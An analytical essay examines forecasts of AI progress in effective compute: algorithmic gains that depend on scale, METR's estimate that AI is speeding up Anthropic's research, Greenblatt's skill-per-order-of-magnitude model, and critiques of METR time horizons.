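All these estimates assume that a better algorithm cuts the computing power needed by the same factor at every model size, so a threefold saving on a small model should also be threefold on a large one. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that the saving from the largest improvement of the past decade varies with model size.

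They began with small Transformers and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network represents word order. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM networks to Transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. Generous allowances for better data, better tokenizers and designs that use only part of the network at a time raise the total to 76, which is about 1/290 of 22,000.

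The researchers then trained models of increasing size, with LSTMs of up to 20 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million. The avoidable loss of the Transformers fell as C^−0.093, where C is now compute, and that of the LSTMs as C^−0.067. Ten times the compute removed 19 per cent of the Transformers' avoidable loss and 14 per cent of the LSTMs'. The Transformer's advantage in compute therefore nearly doubles with each OOM. This advantage was about 8-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. A Transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements hardly changed the slope.

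Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, the curves give a 352-fold saving from LSTMs to early Transformers. The change from Kaplan's division of compute to Hoffmann's gives a further factor of 3.7, and this saving also grows with scale. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,400, much closer to 22,000. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two changes that depend on scale supply 88 per cent of it.

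This makes it harder to divide the credit between compute and algorithms. Suppose a developer moves from a small LSTM to a large Transformer. Switching to the Transformer while the model is still small is worth about 0.9 OOMs, but switching after enlarging the LSTM is worth 2.5. The difference of 1.6 OOMs can't be credited to either cause alone, because it depends on both.

Measured algorithmic progress can even come entirely from added compute. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who keeps the same Transformer design and only increases the compute budget each year. The design's efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The largest gain in the historical record came from the switch to Transformers. GPT-4 was already a Transformer, so later models cannot repeat that gain unless someone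 finds another design that improves faster with compute. Aschenbrenner extended the historical rate without making this distinction.

The largest runs used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the calculation extrapolates almost five OOMs beyond the experiments. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter can put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still pass through the measured results. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning, since few people have studied how to scale them. However, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across these variations. Earlier work on speech also found a steeper slope for Transformers, although Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017 that better designs did not change the slope.

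Data is the main omission. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better data saved more compute than better model designs did. If that holds for large models, better data could keep Aschenbrenner's algorithmic efficiency term growing even without a successor to the Transformer.

### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Aschenbrenner's total has held up well so far. Claude Opus 4.6, released just under three years after GPT-4, has a time horizon of about 12 hours. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, this corresponds to 3.7 OOMs of effective compute above GPT-4, or 3.1 to 4.9 given METR's uncertainty about the horizon. Aschenbrenner had forecast about three OOMs by then, plus an unspecified gain from unhobbling.

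Aschenbrenner's forecast has been more accurate in total than in its components. GPT-4.5, without reasoning, was about 1.3 OOMs above GPT-4 after two years, while the forecast implied 2 OOMs. Reasoning made up the difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures. The best fit gave reasoning models a separate trend line, which starts higher and rises two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Inference compute and reinforcement learning both grew over the same few months, so we can't tell from the data which mattered more.

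Physical compute contributed less than he expected, at least at Anthropic. His rate of 0.5 OOMs a year implies training runs of about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. Most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is at most 0.7 OOMs above GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵. At 0.39 units of capability per OOM, the extra compute adds at most 0.27 units. GPT-5, which took less compute than its predecessor, was 1.05 units above GPT-4. The larger final run would therefore explain at most about a quarter of the improvement on GPT-4 for a Claude model that equalled GPT-5, and a smaller share for a better model.

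The remaining 0.78 units are equivalent to about two OOMs of compute. Reasoning training probably supplied at least half of that. The gap between GPT-4o and o1, which seem to share a pretrained network, is 0.51 units, or 1.3 OOMs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth ten times the pretraining compute, though it also made each answer more expensive. That leaves 0.7 to 1.0 OOMs for better data, better pretraining methods and everything else. These figures are rough because they all depend on the slope from the Llama models.

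Even if compute in the final training run accounts for a small share of progress, compute as a whole may account for a larger share, because developers find better methods by running experiments. These experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, but the count for a finished model leaves them out. Suppose a laboratory's final runs stay the same size for three years while its experiments grow fourfold a year, and its models improve because the experiments find better methods. Anyone who looks only at the final runs will credit the whole gain to algorithms, although the compute used for experiments grew 64-fold. For a similar reason, Ho and colleagues excluded models trained on the output of larger ones.

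*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that growth in the horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. A slowdown in compute would then slow algorithmic progress too. The model assumes that software alone can't drive a takeoff, so it can't be evidence against such a takeoff.

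### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

AI that does research could make algorithmic progress depend less on compute for experiments, or at least get more from each experiment. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed attempt to measure this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

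METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR bases its central figure mainly on the AECI, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

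On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI adds the other 0.7. Compute still matters in this account, because the earlier pace already included steady growth in compute, and METR rules out only that faster growth in training compute caused the change. AI assistants also run on inference compute, so a company that relies on them is still using compute to advance its research.

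The estimate depends on the choice of models and benchmarks. Lorica reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would exaggerate the speed-up. Automating more research tasks could soon make the figure too low.

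Employees' estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, AI progress would not speed up by the same factor, because researchers also wait for experiments to finish. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author guesses that speeding up all of the staff's work fourfold would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast.

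Some observers had expected less. Earlier in the year, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team was surprised. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". According to thezvi, Anthropic put the figure at 1.88, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28, in the documents for its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. This is close to METR's result but not independent of it, since both use Anthropic's index.

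If the speed-up is real, progress since GPT-4 would reach five OOMs of effective compute before Aschenbrenner's date of the end of 2027. If progress ran at one OOM a year until October 2025 and twice that afterwards, the total would reach five around the end of 2026. With the more cautious factor of 1.4, it would do so in mid-2027. His claim about what five OOMs would produce has not come true yet, but the forecast is still open because his date has not passed. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, with only some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

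### How many more orders of magnitude by 2030

Epoch AI recommends four- to fivefold annual growth in compute as the baseline for future training runs, before allowing for bottlenecks. Four more years at that rate, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, would add 2.4 to 2.8 OOMs. That increase would take training runs from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to between 1 × 10²⁹ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Aschenbrenner expects growth to slow sharply soon afterwards. Training clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion are close to the most that companies, or even economies, can afford, and after that budgets can grow only about as fast as the economy. Chipmakers will also have used up the one-time gains from specialising their chips for AI. He estimates that the 2020s will bring about ten OOMs of effective compute, and that if these don't produce AGI, it may be a long way off. He is least sure about algorithms,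 which he thinks will improve more slowly as growth in funding and researchers slows. Gundlach and colleagues' results make that slowdown more likely, because a laboratory that can't afford larger runs may also be unable to find out which new methods work at larger scale.

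## Greenblatt's estimate of what one factor of ten buys

Aschenbrenner counted OOMs of effective compute but described the resulting gains in ability mainly by comparing models with schoolchildren. Ryan Greenblatt proposed a more exact unit in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. He guesses that each OOM lets developers simultaneously run about three times as many copies of a model, make each copy 1.25 times as fast, and raise its skill by 1.2 standard deviations on the scale of a human profession.

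Greenblatt calls the post more speculative and confusing than his usual work. It considers a future in which AI systems do so much of the AI research that removing almost all the human researchers would slow progress by less than 5 per cent. His median guess is that better algorithms would then add six orders of magnitude in a year. The estimate therefore covers gains from software after AI has matched the best researchers, and it may not hold for the models of 2026.

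### Skill in standard deviations

A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely a group is spread around its average. Greenblatt assumes that skill in a profession follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. In a profession of 2 million people, his scale looks like this:

| SDs above the median | Position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th |
| 1 | About 300,000th |
| 2 | About 50,000th |
| 3 | 2,700th |
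| 4 | 63rd |
| 5 | Best on two Earths |
| 6 | Best on 500 Earths |
| 7 | Best on 400,000 Earths |

The imaginary Earths extend the scale past the best living person. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends 7 to 9 standard deviations above the median, because there is a limit to how good a human brain can be.

### Where the figure of 1.2 comes from

| Comparison | Measured, at least roughly | Guessed or assumed | SDs per OOM |
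|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | Percentiles among human candidates | Difference in effective compute | About 1 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 in contests | Contest results; tenfold compute from o1 to o3 | Tenfold compute from o1-preview to o1 | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero during training | Elo rating at each hour | Number of Go players; that one run's curve is typical | 2–4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | Correlation of about 0.3 | That a bigger brain is like more training compute | 2–6 |

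Greenblatt measures the gain on each exam by converting the two models' percentiles into SDs and taking the difference. A model that rises from the 50th to the 84th percentile gains one SD, and so does one that rises from the 84th to the 98th. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the gain was 0.5 SDs on the SAT (the American college admission test), 1.2 on the law-school admission test, 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE (a test for graduate study), and 1.9 on a calculus exam, for an average of 1.2. He estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, so the average gain is 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. For individual exams, the gain ranges from 0.3 to 1.9 SDs per OOM.

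These gains are relative to the people who took each exam, whereas the estimate is about people within a profession. If professionals differ from one another half as much as exam candidates do, a gain of one SD among candidates equals two SDs among professionals. But exam technique may be only a small part of professional skill, which would make the true gain smaller. Greenblatt admits to mixing the two populations but doubts that it matters much compared with his other sources of error.

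The contests were AIME and Codeforces, a site for competitive programming. Each model did about one SD better than the one before it. Greenblatt's guess for o1, like OpenAI's tenfold figure for o3, covers only reinforcement learning. He acknowledges that better methods or data may also have helped. His estimated rate therefore applies to reinforcement learning on contest problems.

AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 2,400, roughly that of the 1,000th-best human, after 15 hours of training. After 40 hours it reached 4,000, somewhat above the best human. That is a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations for 2.7 times the compute, or more than 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude. Greenblatt read these numbers off a graph and warns that progress within a single training run can look misleadingly fast. Jones's comparison of the best Hex models at each compute budget supports this warning,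 although Hex is a different game. Those models gained about 500 Elo points per order of magnitude, while AlphaGo Zero's rise corresponds to about 3,800.

The highest estimate comes from human brains. One SD of brain volume is about 12 per cent, so a brain ten times as large would be 20 SDs larger. People whose brains are one SD larger score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests, and 20 × 0.3 gives 6 SDs per OOM. If a larger network also needs proportionally more data, a brain ten times as large corresponds to 100 times the training compute, and the estimate halves to 3 SDs per OOM. This calculation extends a weak correlation among brains of similar size to brains ten times as large. Age and harmful genes could also affect both brain size and test scores. Greenblatt gives the calculation little weight, but it still raises his estimate.

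He offers no measurements for the other two parts of the unit, the threefold increase in copies and the 1.25-fold increase in speed. These figures are his guess at a combination developers could achieve.

### Six orders of magnitude

Greenblatt starts with 20,000 copies of a model, each working at 50 times human speed, which together do the work of a million researchers. Six orders of magnitude multiply the number of copies by 3⁶, or 729, and the speed by 1.25⁶, or 3.8. He rounds these to 1,000 and 4, which gives 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion workers. Without the rounding, the total is 2.8 billion.

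Skill rises by 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 SDs. Greenblatt assumes the AI starts about one SD below the best human in most research fields (half an SD in AI research), so it ends about six SDs above that person. The table repeats the calculation with lower and higher gains per OOM, taking the best human to be 5 SDs above the median.

| SDs per OOM | Total gain | Above the best human | Above the median | Earths needed to find such a person |
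|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 400,000 |
| 1.2 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 11.2 | 2 × 10²² |
| 2.0 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 16.0 | 8 × 10⁵⁰ |

At 0.5 standard deviations per order of magnitude, the AI would be better than anyone alive but within what Greenblatt thinks a human brain could achieve. At 1.2 it would be well beyond that limit, and at 2 a comparison with people would have little meaning. The exam results alone are compatible with nearly all values from 0.5 to 2.

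The number of copies and their speed are the same in every row, so even the lowest estimate implies billions of workers, each better than the best human. The size of the workforce depends more on the number of OOMs. With three OOMs instead of six, at 1.2 SDs each, the AI would end up 2.6 SDs above the best human and do the work of about 50 million people.

Greenblatt checks the result of 7.2 SDs a second way. He puts the median researcher at an AI company about 3 SDs below the best few. If AI took two years to cross that gap, and AI-run research then made five years' worth of progress in one, the AI would gain 2.5 such gaps, or 7.5 SDs. But the two years are only an illustrative assumption, and with three years the gain would be 5 SDs. With a measured crossing time, this would be the better method, because it would use the rate of progress just before AI took over the research.

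A higher score on this scale may also have little practical effect. In AI research, the best people get far more out of the same computing power than the median researcher does, so Greenblatt expects further skill to keep improving results at first. He is much less sure about 6 SDs beyond the best human, where no one has experience to extrapolate from.

### The rival model based on rank

Greenblatt also offers a model that is easier to picture, in which each OOM improves an AI's rank in its profession 20-fold. An AI that was the 1,000th-best software engineer would become the 50th-best. Six OOMs improve the rank 64 million-fold, which he rounds up to 100 million. An AI that starts as the 100th-best in a field would then be the best across a million Earths. That is about 7 standard deviations above the median, almost the same as in the row for 0.5 SDs per OOM.

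The two models nearly agree for good but unexceptional professionals. Starting at 1.5 SDs above the median, a gain of 1.2 SDs cuts the share of people ahead by a factor of 19, compared with a constant factor of 20 in the rank model. The bell curve thins out faster further from the median, so the same gain cuts the share by a factor of 1,000 when it starts at 5 SDs and by about 370,000 when it starts at 10. If x is the number of OOMs and a is a constant, the share of people ahead falls as 10^(−ax) in the rank model and roughly as 10^(−(ax)²) in the bell-curve model.

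Greenblatt prefers to measure ability above the human range in standard deviations because of Go. He thinks a Go program trained today with 10²⁵ FLOP would be 3 to 8 OOMs past the point where programs overtook the best human. He also judges that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, though no match could test this. Under the rank model, a program three OOMs past the best human would match the best player from only 8,000 Earths, and matching the best from a billion would take almost seven OOMs. The example is therefore evidence against the rank model only if the program would be less than about seven OOMs past the best human.

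Greenblatt suspects that the rank model is more accurate around the level of top humans, since AI has historically taken longer to pass through that range than the other model implies. This is a problem for the estimate of 6 SDs, because the exams and contests that support it all compare AI models with living people.

### METR's time horizon

Greenblatt's unit also assumes that a gain on tests is a gain in professional skill, which is the last of the four steps in the argument from past gains. METR's time horizon comes closer to real work than an exam does. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to complete tasks and records how long they take, then has models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve such as

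P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time is the human's, so a model with a horizon of 12 hours may finish such a task in minutes.

Marcus's main objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that success half the time is a low standard. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50 per cent and four hours at 80 per cent, which makes β equal to 1. If the curve keeps this shape, the horizon at 95 per cent is 16/19 of an hour, or about 50 minutes. METR's tasks can't confirm that, because a success rate of 95 per cent is hard to measure with so few tasks of each length.

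The measurement has also become unstable for the most capable models. METR (2026) acknowledged that its suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could move the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help, but a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

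Multiplying the horizon by a given factor does not always reflect the same gain in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Lee's figures, the horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, so most of that tenfold rise fell within the easier range. A forecaster who converts that rise into a gain per OOM of compute will overestimate the improvement.

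*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates that time horizons have recently grown tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on compute. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. He had thought that successful scaling might bring an eight-hour horizon by then. Large increases in reinforcement learning and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced very large jumps. This is some evidence against the higher estimates of how much an order of magnitude of compute improves models, at least for the models of that time.

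Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A computer scores every task, no task involves other people or AI agents, few require saving a scarce resource, and few carry a penalty for a single mistake. METR itself lists these differences from real work. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small and unrepresentative group. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of any job, but a model that completes longer programming tasks has still improved at programming.

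METR addressed part of this in November 2026 with an updated set of tests, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did less well on tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

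### Naam's comparison with real research tasks

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He used success rates that Google and OpenAI had published for tasks their own researchers gave to AI agents. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

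Naam compares these times with a rule of thumb that the 80 per cent horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rule gives horizons of roughly six hours, 41 times Google's figure, and nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Passing METR's type of curve through the middle of each range gives these rough horizons:

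| Month in 2026 | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

At a 50 per cent success rate, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while at 80 per cent it hardly changed. The 80 per cent figures are less reliable, because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than the two ranges used to fit it. Even so, the choice of 80 per cent makes a large difference to Naam's conclusion about growth.

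One possible reason is that some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If 15 per cent of requests are impossible as written, an agent must complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and he says its uncertainty doesn't change his main conclusions.

METR and OpenAI also base their task times on different people. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam reports an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes METR's programmer ten hours might then count as a one-hour task at OpenAI. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is three- to fourfold. A horizon that doubles every four months would close it in seven or eight months. Naam is right that the gap exceeds tenfold, but most of it (on a logarithmic scale) may come from this difference in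 whose times are used.

The mix of tasks also changes. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of its improvement might come from changes in what researchers delegate. This could bias the trend in either direction. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will raise the success rate, while those who give agents harder work will lower it even as the agents improve. METR's fixed tasks avoid this problem but are less like real work.

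Agents can also be valuable without working reliably on their own. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. This fits thezvi's view, which predates Naam's post, that AI is already speeding up research. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Whether an agent saves time depends on how easily someone can find its errors, which a success rate does not measure.

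Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those for launching them and 25 per cent of those for writing the code that serves finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, agents would complete all three without help about 7 per cent of the time. Greenblatt expects such unevenness to last, with AI far better than any human at some subtasks by the time it matches top experts overall. A gain of 1.2 SDs averaged over a profession could therefore speed up a project a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether it improved the tasks holding the project back.
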